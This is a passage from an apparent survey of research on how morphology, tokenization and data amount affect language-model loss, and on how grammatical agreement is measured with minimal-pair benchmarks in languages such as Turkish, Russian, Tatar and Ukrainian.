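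In the Bibles, the number of distinct word forms was the best predictor of difficulty, but only for models that used byte-pair encoding. Morphology could still be a cause, since inflection is a major source of distinct forms. In the parliamentary data, the two measures had a correlation of about 0.7, and Mielke and colleagues conceded that the original claim might be true after all. Difficulty also varied between translations into the same language, with a standard deviation of about 5% among 11 German Bibles, compared with about 8% among all 106 Bibles.

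In *Morphology Matters*, Park, Steimel and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the disagreement with 145 Bibles in 92 languages. They tested 12 morphological features from a linguistic database, using grammar books to fill many of its gaps. They trained LSTMs on text split into characters, by byte-pair encoding, and by Morfessor, a program that tries to find meaningful word parts. In one Turkish verse, byte-pair encoding left *kılıçla* ("with the sword") whole, whereas Morfessor split it into *kılıç* and *la*.

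| Units | Features linked to the loss | Correlation of the loss with the number of word forms |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0 of 12 | 0.19 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 6 of 12 | 0.80 |
| Morfessor | 4 of 12 | 0.50 |

All these losses are totals per verse, so the number of tokens doesn't distort them. Morfessor gave a lower loss than byte-pair encoding in 66 of the 92 languages. In the seven languages for which hand-written grammatical analysers were available, splitting words with them worked best. At least for these models, trained on fewer than 17,000 verses, how hard an inflected language was to predict therefore depended largely on how its words were split. With so little text, a model sees many whole-word tokens only a few times, so splitting them into recurring parts should help more than it would in a large corpus.

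### Tokens or data?

In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) confirmed a performance gap between agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, and fusional ones. They found it in older results for 50 languages, in the test scores of large multilingual models, and in the perplexities of 1,989 small models covering 252 languages. They then tested three explanations for the gap.

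The first explanation was that tokenizers split agglutinative words in the wrong places. Their test, MorphScore, checks whether a tokenizer puts a boundary at one chosen point in a word, usually between stem and ending. Splitting *books* into *book* and *s* scores 1, and splitting it into *boo* and *ks* scores 0. Words that remain a single token are left out. In a sample of 11 agglutinative and 11 fusional languages, the agglutinative ones averaged 66.3% and the fusional ones 53.3%, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. MorphScore also didn't correlate significantly with perplexity (p = 0.580), although that test had only 15 data points and could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

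The second explanation was that tokenizers are less efficient for agglutinative languages. These languages did need 3.5% more tokens for the same content, but the number of tokens did not predict perplexity. More tokens would also lower the loss per token, so the extra tokens alone could not have made agglutinative languages look worse. A measure of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary explained about 3% of the variation in perplexity, while the type of language explained 10%.

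The remaining possible explanation was the amount of training data. Some languages need five times as many bytes as English to express the same content (a byte premium of 5), so a megabyte of text in those languages contains less content. Arnett and Bergen used Goldfish, a set of single-language models whose developers had scaled the training data to compensate for this. The average perplexity was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones, a difference that was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that disparities in the amount of data explain the gap and that no language is harder to learn because of its type of morphology.

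Poelman and colleagues dispute this conclusion. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 13 studies, so a p-value of 0.077 is only weak evidence that there is no difference. The Goldfish models also differed from the earlier ones in vocabulary size, training data and languages, so the scaling may not have caused the change. Only three languages appeared in the tests of all three explanations. A clean experiment would train two models per language that differ only in whether the amount of data is adjusted for the byte premium.

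Poelman and colleagues also object to MorphScore, which gives *g-a-t-h-e-r-e-d* a full score because one of its seven boundaries is correct. Turkish *arabaları* gets a full score when split as *araba-ları*, although *ları* still combines two suffixes. When they checked every boundary in 13 languages, neither type of language consistently scored higher. Their more fundamental objection is to comparing perplexity between models with different tokenizers and different test texts. This objection applies both to the evidence that a gap exists and to the evidence that it vanishes.

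One paper proposes counting how many different tokens can follow a given token within a word. In parliamentary text, the average was 2.1 for English, 3.1 for Romanian and 7.1 for Finnish. More possible continuations should make prediction harder, but the paper does not test this against the losses of actual models.

In their survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) mostly agree with Arnett and Bergen. They conclude that gaps between languages rarely reflect intrinsic difficulty and often shrink once researchers equalize tokenization, encoding and data. Part of the survey's evidence comes from Arnett and Bergen, so the same objections apply to that part. Other evidence, such as the experiments with Morfessor, also supports the finding that the gaps shrink, but whether they would disappear completely is still unknown.

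### Do better word splits produce better forms?

A model may not need well-placed token boundaries to produce correct word forms, even if such boundaries lower its loss. Arabic is a demanding test because much of its morphology lies inside the word. The root *k-t-b*, associated with writing, combines with a pattern of vowels and added consonants to give *maktūb*, "written". A tokenizer that splits words into consecutive pieces cannot separate the root from the pattern.

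In *Morphemes Without Borders*, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a root and a pattern and asked for the resulting word. The test included 130 real combinations and 100 with invented roots, which a model cannot have memorized. The table shows four of the models. The third column shows a score for how often a tokenizer's pieces match complete meaningful parts of words in standard Arabic text.

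| Model | Tokens per word | Match with word parts (F1, %) | Correct forms, invented roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 35.3 | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 24.6 | 92% |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 34.3 | 52% |
| ALLaM | 1.24 | 39.4 | 20% |

Across all seven models, Alakeel and colleagues found no consistent correlation between the quality of the tokenizer's splits and the accuracy of the forms the model produced. GPT-4 had the most fragmented words and the worst match, yet came second in accuracy. ALLaM, developed for Arabic, had the best match but got only a fifth of the invented words right. Fanar, the only model whose developers had used information about word structure to build the tokenizer, fell in between.

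This shows that a model can learn to build words correctly even when its tokenizer splits them in the wrong places. The tokenizer may still affect performance, and GPT-4 might have done even better with a different one. Isolating that effect would require models that are identical except for their tokenizers, but these models also differed in size, training data and ability to follow instructions.

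### Which comparisons are valid

Poelman and colleagues accept perplexity comparisons between models that share a tokenizer and a test text. If only the segmentation of the text differs, they accept comparisons after perplexity is converted to a common unit such as characters. They reject comparisons between languages, even on translated text. Others compare languages by total bits on translations of the same text, which is defensible as a rough indication if the differences between languages are large compared with those between translators.

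| What differs | Suitable measure | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | Loss per token or perplexity | None from tokenization or content |
| Model and tokenizer | Bits per byte or per character | The total usually counts only one division into tokens |
| Test text, same language | None | Some texts are more predictable |
| Language | Total bits on translations, as a rough indication | Translations differ in content and style |

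The third row matters for the Romanian fables. The fable model's perplexity of about 2.4 is far below the usual values for general text, but the fables follow a fixed template and use a limited vocabulary. Nadăș and colleagues therefore advise using perplexity only to compare their models with one another. Those models share a tokenizer and a kind of text, so differences in their losses reflect differences in prediction. Comparing their perplexity with that of an English model on web pages would not show which model has the better command of its language's grammar.

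## How is agreement accuracy measured, and what have the tests found?

Agreement tests compare the probabilities that a model gives to the two sentences of a minimal pair, such as "The boys walk" and "The boys walks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Because both sentences are scored with the same model and tokenizer, these tests avoid most of the problems of comparing losses.

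### Why sentences come in pairs

A sentence can be improbable because of what it means or because it contains an error. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate these two causes mathematically. They imagine a writer who has a message m in mind and either words it correctly (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string of words s is then:

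P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum is over all possible messages and both values of g. Hu and colleagues assume that every message has exactly one correct wording, that errors are rare and about equally likely for every message, and that a sentence with an error is usually close to the correct wording.

Their example uses the eight strings formed by "The" or "A", then "moon" or "moons", then "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. People seldom have reason to write about several moons. GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, gave the incorrect "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge".

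An ungrammatical sentence can be more common than a grammatical one even if errors are rare. Suppose that for every 100 times people write "The moon emerges", they write "The moon emerge" twice by mistake and "The moons emerge" once. The error is twice as common as "The moons emerge", but only one-fiftieth as common as "The moon emerges", the correct version of the same message.

Hu and colleagues approximate the log-probability of a correct sentence as log P(m), where P(m) is the probability of its message, and that of its incorrect version as log P(m) + log ε + log A. Here ε is the probability of an error, and A depends on how many kinds of error are possible and how common similar messages are. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels log P(m), so the comparison doesn't depend on how common the message is.

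This comparison only works if both sentences suggest the same message. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by one letter, but most readers would take the second to be about one moon. A test of verb agreement is therefore better controlled if it changes the verb, not the subject.

Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Mandarin Chinese. As predicted, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together. The difference between them also correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found the two sentences. This second correlation weakened in English as the paired sentences differed more in meaning, but it did not clearly weaken in Chinese.

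They also predicted that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs were broken up and pooled. They measured separation by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. The AUC never exceeded 0.75 for GPT-2 or the much larger Llama 3 70B, although both models passed about 80% of pairs. The two figures are roughly comparable, since an AUC is an accuracy on random pairs, and the difference looks modest. But the best AUCs came from scores that correct for sentence length. Uncorrected probability, which most pair tests use, separated the pooled sentences less well.

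### Should a model need the second sentence?

People can judge a sentence without seeing a second version of it. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, argue that if models need the comparison, they already differ from people. They also argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, a probability threshold should separate correct sentences from incorrect ones. They searched for the best threshold for each of 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but these thresholds classified only 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly.

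Leivada and two colleagues asked models whether single sentences were correct, and the models did worse than people. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) reanalysed the material with minimal pairs, each made up of a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one, and reached a much more favourable conclusion. It also found that the less surprising a sentence was to a model, relative to the other sentence in its pair, the more likely people were to call it grammatical. Leivada and colleagues consider this a double standard, because people had to judge single sentences while models only had to rank two. They add that models might prefer correct sentences only because these are more common in the training text.

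Hu and colleagues reply that their account implies no probability threshold will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Some messages are so much more probable than others that the difference outweighs the effect of an error, even in a model that has learned the grammar. Sentences can also be arbitrarily long, so for any ungrammatical sentence with a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical ones have a lower probability. They also argue that a fair test has to suit whatever it tests, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube.

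This answers the argument from thresholds, but a model's preferences could still rest on the frequency of word sequences rather than on rules. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built 12,866 pairs in 33 languages around words such as *anymore*, which usually need a negation, so "She does not drink milk anymore" is correct and "She drinks milk anymore" is not. As a check, they trained much simpler 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four words before it. These preferred the correct sentence in 63.2% of the pairs on average. Twelve multilingual language models averaged 94.5% on the pairs that the 5-gram models got right and 87.7% on the pairs that they got wrong. Short word sequences therefore make the test easier, but they can't explain most of the language models' success.

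### Building pairs for 101 languages

The English test *BLiMP* (2019) contains 67 types of sentence pair, with 1,000 pairs of each. Linguists wrote templates, and a program filled them with words. Writing templates by hand for a hundred languages would take a lot of expert work, so Jumelet and colleagues built MultiBLiMP with an automated process that has four steps.

The first method is to extract sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which each word is labelled with its grammatical features and its links to other words. A program looks for a verb whose subject is a noun. It skips sentences with typing errors or foreign words, and subjects joined by "and", whose parts may differ in gender or number.

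The second step is to validate that the language requires agreement. For each grammatical feature and word order, the program counts how often the verb matches its subject in real text. These are the figures for number in Dutch and Turkish:

| Subject | Dutch verbs that match | Turkish verbs that match |
|---|---|---|
| Plural, before the verb | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Plural, after the verb | 99.0% | 0.0% |
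| Singular, before the verb | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Singular, after the verb | 99.2% | 98.2% |

The program discards any condition whose rate is significantly below 90%. This excludes Turkish sentences with plural subjects, where the singular verb is also correct and more common. A model would fail these pairs because it predicts Turkish well. Turkish sentences with singular subjects remain, since a plural verb there is an error.

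Where the counts are too small to show whether the agreement rate is above or below 90%, Jumelet and colleagues call agreement uncertain but keep the pairs. Only 87 of the 101 languages have at least one condition in which agreement is certain, so some pairs in the other 14 may consist of two correct sentences.

In the third step, the program searches UniMorph and the annotated texts for a form of the verb with a different number, gender or person, and substitutes it. A sentence can yield several pairs, for example by changing *is* to *are* and to *am*.

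The program's last step is to balance the test by keeping at most 100 pairs per condition and favouring sentences with rarer properties, so that a few common verbs don't dominate. This also ensures that the test includes hard sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet are…", in which a singular noun, called an attractor, stands between a plural subject and its verb. Balancing reduced 1.4 million candidate pairs to 128,321. People checked only samples from some of the languages.

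### Large models and small ones

Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 large language models. Llama 3 70B (2024) and Gemma 3 27B (2025) did best, with an average accuracy of 90.2%. The table groups languages by how common they are on the web, into the rarest 60%, the next 30% and the most common 10%.

| Model | Rare languages | Middle group | Common languages | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, before post-training | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 90.2% |
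| Llama 3 70B, after post-training | 80.3% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 89.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before post-training | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, after post-training | 73.1% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 85.8% |

The better versions of these models get about one pair in 50 wrong in the common languages and about one in five wrong in the rare ones, a large gap that the average does not show.

The small single-language Goldfish models, each trained on at most one gigabyte of text, did slightly better. They averaged 93.8% on the 70 languages they cover, compared with 93.2% for Gemma and 92.6% for Llama on the same languages. Goldfish models were significantly better than all others in 14 languages, many of them rare, while Gemma led in three and Llama in two. In most languages, no model had a significant lead. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the Goldfish models benefit from the quantity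 and quality of their data or from each model handling only one language.

After adjusting for model size and family, Jumelet and colleagues found that post-training lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models write worse sentences, since post-training teaches them to answer users, while the test measures the probabilities of isolated sentences from existing text. When the researchers put the sentences in the chat format for Gemma, accuracy didn't improve.

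Including a language in pretraining seems to help more than adding it in post-training. EuroLLM 9B, which was pretrained on 35 mostly European languages, significantly outperformed Llama 3 8B in 19 of the 32 that the test covers. Aya 8B, which was post-trained on 23 languages, significantly outperformed Llama 3 8B in only eight of the 18 that the test covers. These models differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

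In a further analysis, models' preference for the correct sentence in a pair was weaker when the sentence contained attractors that didn't match the subject or when its overall perplexity was high, but not when the subject and verb were farther apart. The preference was stronger for person than for number or gender, perhaps because first- and second-person subjects are usually one of a few pronouns, while a model has to learn the gender of every noun.

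### Tests for Russian, Turkish and Tatar

MultiBLiMP covers only verbs and participles that agree with their subjects. It does not test adjective endings, such as that of *bună* in the Romanian *fată bună* ("good girl"). Tests for single languages cover more of the grammar.

*RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024) tests models on Russian sentences from Wikipedia, news and books, each paired with a copy that has one error introduced by rule. It has 45 types of pair, including adjective agreement, case, negation and tense, with 1,000 pairs each. People scored above 95% on every type. The 25 models did well on word endings and on agreement between neighbouring words, but were weaker where the correct form depends on the structure of the sentence. Adding an attractor lowered accuracy on verb agreement by up to 10%.

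Taktasheva and colleagues removed pairs whose correct sentence a model had probably seen in training. This lowered most models' accuracy, in some cases by about 12 percentage points, so memorization may inflate scores on tests that use existing text. However, the filter identifies familiar sentences by their high probabilities, so the remaining sentences also tend to have rare words, which could explain part of the drop.

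*TurBLiMP* (Başar, Padovani and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 16 grammatical phenomena in Turkish, with 1,000 minimal pairs for each. It places particular emphasis on flexible word order and on subordinate clauses, which Turkish forms with suffixes. Başar and colleagues also collected human judgments and found that even large models had trouble with constructions that people find easy.

For *TatBLiMP*, Saetov and Gaynullin (2026) adapted the Turkish test to Tatar, a related language that has about five million speakers and isn't in MultiBLiMP. They built 1,248 pairs of 16 types, and a native speaker approved each pair. They took about a quarter of the correct sentences from Tatar prose and poetry, adapted about a third from the Turkish test, and wrote the rest. One type is new and tests the noun after a numeral. Tatar uses the singular there, as in *biş kitap* (literally "five book"),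 and the incorrect version uses the plural, as Russian and English would.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, total probability | Accuracy, per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| TATlit | 478 million | 0.975 | 0.958 |
| Goldfish | 125 million | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Tweety | 7 billion | 0.956 | 0.915 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.924 | 0.839 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 0.889 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.811 | 0.708 |
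| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 0.803 | 0.677 |

The first three models in the table had extensive training on Tatar, and they beat general models with up to a thousand times as many parameters. Light adaptation to Tatar was not enough for mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters and came last at 0.736. Official support for the language did not guarantee a good score either for Qwen3, the only one of the four general models whose developers list Tatar.

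TATlit's training on Tatar literature may have given it an advantage on a test with literary sentences. But this can't explain why the Goldfish model, which was not specifically a literary model, scored nearly the same. Together with the MultiBLiMP results, this suggests that the amount of text in a language, and the share of a model's training devoted to it, matter more for agreement than model size, at least where text is scarce.

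The Tatar test is less well controlled than MultiBLiMP in one respect. Its pairs for verb agreement change the subject and keep the verb, for instance by turning "libraries" into "library" before a plural verb. As in the moons example, the two sentences may then suggest different meanings, and a model may give one a higher probability for that reason.

### The Ukrainian vocative

For Ukrainian, MultiBLiMP tests only subject-verb agreement. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) uses 1,444 pairs to test other rules of the standard language and keeps verb agreement as a control. Two native speakers rated a quarter of the pairs without seeing the answers. They agreed in 98.1% of cases, and in 1.1% both rejected the intended answer. The researchers removed the group of pairs that contained these cases.

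The table shows the average accuracy of 19 models with up to 12 billion parameters. Calques are expressions copied from Russian, and "verb government" is the case a verb requires its object to take.

| Rule | Total probability | Per token | Prompting | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement (control) | 0.951 | 0.886 | 0.838 | 300 |
| Adjective agreement | 0.869 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 300 |
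| Noun after a numeral | 0.845 | 0.839 | 0.756 | 300 |
| Avoiding calques | 0.773 | 0.649 | 0.681 | 184 |
| Verb government | 0.768 | 0.664 | 0.648 | 60 |
| Vocative | 0.153 | 0.323 | 0.325 | 300 |

The vocative is the case for addressing someone. Standard Ukrainian requires *Oleže, zajdy* ("Oleh, come in"), but the models usually preferred *Oleh, zajdy*, with the name in the nominative, its dictionary form. Their accuracy was 0.153, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For the 16 models without special training on Ukrainian, it was 0.079. A model can therefore handle verb agreement almost perfectly and still systematically prefer the wrong form in another part of the grammar.

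Adjective agreement, at 0.869, was also clearly harder than verb agreement. Scores on verbs alone could therefore overstate overall agreement accuracy in languages like Romanian, where adjectives often require agreement.

Two of the models with extra Ukrainian training can be compared with the models they came from. Overall accuracy rose from 0.801 to 0.889 for Lapa 12B and from 0.766 to 0.868 for MamayLM, which has 4 billion parameters. Accuracy on the vocative rose more, from 0.267 to 0.560 for Lapa and from 0.247 to 0.510 for MamayLM. Accuracy on verb agreement was already almost perfect, staying at 1.000 for Lapa and rising from 0.997 to 1.000 for MamayLM, so a test of verb agreement alone would have missed nearly all the benefit of the training.

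The results for calques suggest that a model may prefer a non-standard form when that form is common in everyday Ukrainian. Only seven of the 46 expressions had an average accuracy below 0.5, and in each of these the non-standard variant is common. For "to raise a question", for example, the standard expression is *porušyty pytannja*, but many people write *pidnjaty pytannja*. The general models chose the standard expression in 16% of cases and the models with extra Ukrainian training in 25%. Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that more Ukrainian text helps with forms that are rare in multilingual data, but not with errors that Ukrainians often make in writing.

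Since an ideal predictor would reproduce such errors, a model could have a low loss and still fail these pairs. This may also explain the low scores on the vocative, but confirming that would require counting how often each form of address appears in the training text.

### Asking the model which sentence is correct

These tests require probabilities that are available for models with public weights, but often not for commercial ones. Leivada and colleagues note that OpenAI stopped returning them for most of its models. None of the tests above includes the strongest commercial models of 2026, so their results don't show how well the best current systems handle agreement. The alternative is prompting, or asking a model directly which sentence is correct.

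Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than its knowledge of grammar. As Hu and colleagues point out, a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could know the structure of a language as well as one that had, and still be unable to answer the question. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) tested both prompting and direct comparison of sentence probabilities on English minimal pairs. In one version of the prompt, the researchers asked whether each sentence was "a good sentence of English" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Prompting revealed less grammatical knowledge than direct comparison did.

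Babarytskyi and colleagues showed their models both sentences in each pair, labelled A and B, and asked which followed the norms of standard Ukrainian. They then swapped the sentences and asked again. A model that judges the content should choose the same sentence both times. Ten of the 19 models did so for fewer than 5% of the pairs, because they nearly always named the same letter. Choosing at random would have given the same sentence twice for about half the pairs.

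Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, made more difference here than size. No model without it chose the same sentence in more than 20% of pairs, even at 12 billion parameters. The four models that exceeded 60% all had instruction tuning. But accuracy measured by probability was lower after tuning in five of the six models tested both with and without it, consistent with the results for MultiBLiMP.

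Prompted scores can still be informative when a model prefers one letter, if researchers average over both orders of the sentences. Suppose a model favours A by 3 nats regardless of content and the correct sentence by 0.5 nats. The correct sentence leads by 3.5 nats when it is A and trails by 2.5 when it is B. On average it leads by 0.5 nats, although the model answers "A" both times. Babarytskyi and colleagues scored their prompts with such an average. Gemma 3 12B reached 0.846, although it chose the same sentence in both orders for only 19% of pairs. They attribute this high score to its preference for one position, but averaging should cancel a constant preference, and a model that ignored the content would score about 0.5. The score more likely reflects some knowledge that a single question would fail to reveal.

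When models answered consistently, the two methods mostly gave similar results. For three of the four most consistent models, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, scored 0.766 by probability and 0.731 by prompting. Jumelet and colleagues cite research in which prompting gave better results than probabilities for larger models, so prompting's disadvantage may disappear as models improve. For commercial models, asking in both orders at least shows whether the answers depend on position.

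### Total, per token or per byte

Most of these tests compare the two sentences' total log-probabilities, each summed over all tokens. The words before the changed form are the same in both sentences, so any difference comes from that form and what follows it. The score must include the rest of the sentence when a verb precedes its subject, because either verb form may be equally plausible until the subject appears. Jumelet and colleagues scored whole sentences for this reason.

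The total log-probability tends to favour shorter sentences, since every additional token lowers it. In the Ukrainian test, vocative forms were on average 0.46 tokens longer than nominatives. Dividing the total by the number of tokens offsets this but can create the opposite bias, because the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict once the first is known, and they raise the average.

In this invented example, the same two sentences receive opposite verdicts:

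| | Sentence with nominative | Sentence with vocative |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5 | 6 |
| Total log-probability | −15.0 nats | −16.2 nats |
| Log-probability per token | −3.0 nats | −2.7 nats |

The model ranks the nominative higher by total score but the vocative higher by average score per token. Lapa 12B showed the same effect, with a vocative accuracy of 0.560 by total score and 0.950 per token, so whether it appears to have learned the vocative depends largely on the scoring method. For the 16 general models, accuracy rose only from 0.079 to 0.227, so the finding that they usually rank the wrong form higher holds under both methods.

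Saetov and Gaynullin divide each sentence's log-probability by its number of bytes, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. On the Tatar pairs, this lowered the scores of the specially trained TATlit and Goldfish models by about 0.02, and those of the four general models by 0.08 to 0.13. They take this as evidence that the general models had benefited from differences in length. This is plausible for pairs in which the incorrect sentence is longer, such as those with an unnecessary plural ending. But dividing by length also favours the longer sentence, so part of the drop may come from a bias in the new method.

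For well-matched pairs, total log-probability has a better theoretical basis than a score corrected for length. In the model by Hu and colleagues, taking the difference in total log-probability cancels out the message. The Ukrainian control also supports using the total. When the researchers divided by the number of tokens, accuracy on verb agreement, which models handle well, fell from 0.951 to 0.886. Correcting for length is more useful for sentences without partners, which can differ greatly in length.

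No formula completely removes the tokenizer's influence. In MultiBLiMP, models were more likely to fail when the tokenizer split the correct form into more pieces than the incorrect one. *A Morphology-Aware Evaluation of Turkish Syntax in Large Language Models* (Başar and Bisazza, 2026) found that the number of tokens, the number of meaningful word parts and sentence length predicted little of the models' performance, but could still bias it systematically. An uneven mix of suffixes in the test could also significantly affect the results. In the same study, models tended to perform better when their tokenizers' splits matched word parts, whereas the Arabic study by Alakeel and colleagues found no consistent relationship.

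### Scores near the ceiling

On verb agreement in well-resourced languages, many models score so close to 100% that the tests can barely distinguish them. The same is true of most of the Tatar test for models trained on enough Tatar. At such high scores, errors in the tests become important. In a sample of RuBLiMP, about 5% of the pairs did not clearly isolate the intended error. If a perfect model passed half of these by chance, it would score about 97.5%, so a difference between 97% and 98% would mean little.

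Scores also depend on how researchers build the pairs. Taktasheva and colleagues compared their test with an older one that contains about 40,000 Russian pairs but only 126 different words in its correct sentences. By their count, 20% of the older test's pairs were implausible in meaning and 15% did not isolate the intended rule. The same models' accuracy on Russian agreement differed by up to 35% between the two tests.

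Testing harder rules can restore some of the differences between models. On the 28 languages that both tests cover, Güven and colleagues found that six models averaged 94.4% on MultiBLiMP and 89.7% on their own pairs with words like *anymore*. The gap was practically zero for the strongest model, Gemma 3 27B, but reached 11 percentage points for models with weaker agreement. A good score on verb agreement is therefore a poor guide to performance on rarer constructions unless the model is strong overall.

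The choice of rules is a further weakness. TatBLiMP took most of its types from the Turkish test, which followed the English one. As a result, it leaves out vowel harmony, the rule that the vowels of a suffix must match those of the stem. "Books" is *kitaplar* in Tatar, and *kitaplär* is wrong. Saetov and Gaynullin consider this the part of the grammar that native speakers notice first. They excluded it because every incorrect form in their test had to be a real word, so that a model couldn't pass by rejecting unfamiliar strings. This restriction removes all vowel harmony errors, since forms like *kitaplär* are not words. They propose adding these errors in a second test that controls for how common the stems are.

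Even with a perfect set of pairs, agreement accuracy would not show how strongly a model prefers the correct form. The two models from the earlier example give the correct ending probabilities of 0.98 and 0.80. If every pair compared the correct ending with the only alternative, both models would score 100%, although the second writes ten times as many wrong endings when sampling. Jumelet and colleagues also report the average difference in log-probability, which would be 3.9 nats for the first model and 1.4 for the second. But this still measures how a model rates existing sentences, and Saetov and Gaynullin caution that recognizing an error is easier than writing correct Tatar.

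## Does a lower loss bring better grammar?

Agreement accuracy and loss are both computed from a model's probabilities, but one can improve without the other. How the two are related can also depend on whether one compares different models, successive checkpoints (copies saved during training) of one model, or different sentences scored by one finished model. For example, a model may be less accurate on agreement in sentences it predicts badly, yet more accurate overall than another model with a lower loss.

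In most of the studies below, models of the same design did better on grammar when they had more training text or more parameters, and where researchers reported the loss, it usually fell too. The clearest mismatches between loss and grammar appeared across models of different designs, in certain constructions, and in models trained too long on a small corpus.

### Early comparisons between designs

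In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) trained four types of neural network and a 5-gram model on 1 to 42 million tokens of English newspaper text. The table shows each model's perplexity per word on the same held-out text.

| Model | 1 million tokens | 5 million | 14 million | 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.2 | 65.5 | 59.1 | 57.1 |
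| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 71.8 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| RNNG | 122.5 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 | 529.9 | 183.1 | 37.0 | 32.1 |
| 5-gram | 240.2 | 158.6 | 125.6 | 106.1 |

They then tested the models on 34 sets of sentences, each targeting one aspect of syntax. A model passes an item only if its probabilities meet every condition for that set. Most sets have several conditions, so guessing scores about 25%.

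The RNNG, or recurrent neural network grammar, builds a tree of the sentence's structure as it predicts the words. It had a higher perplexity than the LSTM at every corpus size but did better on the syntactic tests. This is evidence that the design with the lower perplexity can be worse at syntax. However, the RNNG learned from sentences that a parser had annotated with their structure, while the LSTM had no such annotations. The RNNG's reported perplexity is also probably somewhat too high, because Hu and colleagues approximated each probability by adding up only the most likely trees.

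GPT-2's loss and syntax, by contrast, improved together as it got more text. Among the neural models, it was the worst on both measures with the two smaller corpora and the best on both with the two larger ones. In a preliminary test, GPT-2 models that predicted whole words instead of word pieces still had good perplexity, but their syntactic scores fell sharply. Perplexity is a poor basis for that comparison, though, because the whole-word models in this study replaced very rare words with general classes for unknown words, which are easier to predict. For the same reason, the perplexities of models trained on different amounts of text are not strictly comparable.

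Only three of the 34 sets test subject-verb agreement. Six others use sentences such as "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", which is grammatical but misleads readers until they reach *found*. A model passes if its probabilities show a similar pattern of surprise. A model that fails differs from human readers but would not necessarily write wrong forms. Model design generally affected the scores more than the amount of training text did, but models trained on the smallest corpus did poorly on agreement.

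Two years later, *Composition, Attention, or Both?* (Yoshida and Oseki, 2022) used the same tests and the largest of these corpora to compare seven models with about 16.6 million parameters each. The five that learned sentence structure explicitly generally did better than the two ordinary models on both perplexity and syntax. But among those five, PLM and PLM-mask had better perplexity and worse overall accuracy than the RNNG and a new design, the composition attention grammar (CAG). The table gives accuracy averaged over three training runs.

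| Model | All tests | Subject-verb agreement | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 56.6% | 43.9% | 26.9% |
| Transformer | 48.1% | 21.1% | 3.7% |
| PLM | 75.4% | 81.3% | 61.1% |
| PLM-mask | 69.6% | 80.7% | 42.7% |
| RNNG | 81.1% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| CAG | 83.8% | 79.5% | 87.0% |

On subject-verb agreement, the two models with better perplexity scored slightly higher than the RNNG and the CAG, but the differences are about as large as those between training runs. Much of the overall gap comes from licensing, which covers words like *any* and *ever* and reflexive pronouns such as *herself*. Since a reflexive has to match its subject, the gap may still extend to some kinds of agreement. Yoshida and Oseki supplied the correct sentence structure when calculating the perplexity of the five structured models, so these models' advantage in perplexity over the two ordinary models is not based on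 an equal comparison.

Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, compared LSTMs and Transformers with almost the same number of parameters (68 and 67 million), trained on the same text from English Wikipedia. The Transformers had an average perplexity of 47.1 and the LSTMs 53.6, a difference in loss of 0.13 nats per token. The Transformers also scored slightly higher on BLiMP (71.9% versus 70.4%), a statistically significant difference.

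The experiment also included 15 versions of the training text, each without examples of one construction, so that a model could learn the rule only from related constructions. On the missing constructions, the Transformers averaged 68.8% and the LSTMs 66.7%. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.258), and Jumelet concluded that perplexity does not predict how well a model generalizes. Yet the Transformers led by 2.1 points here, compared with 1.5 on BLiMP as a whole. With only 15 versions and very uneven effects, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

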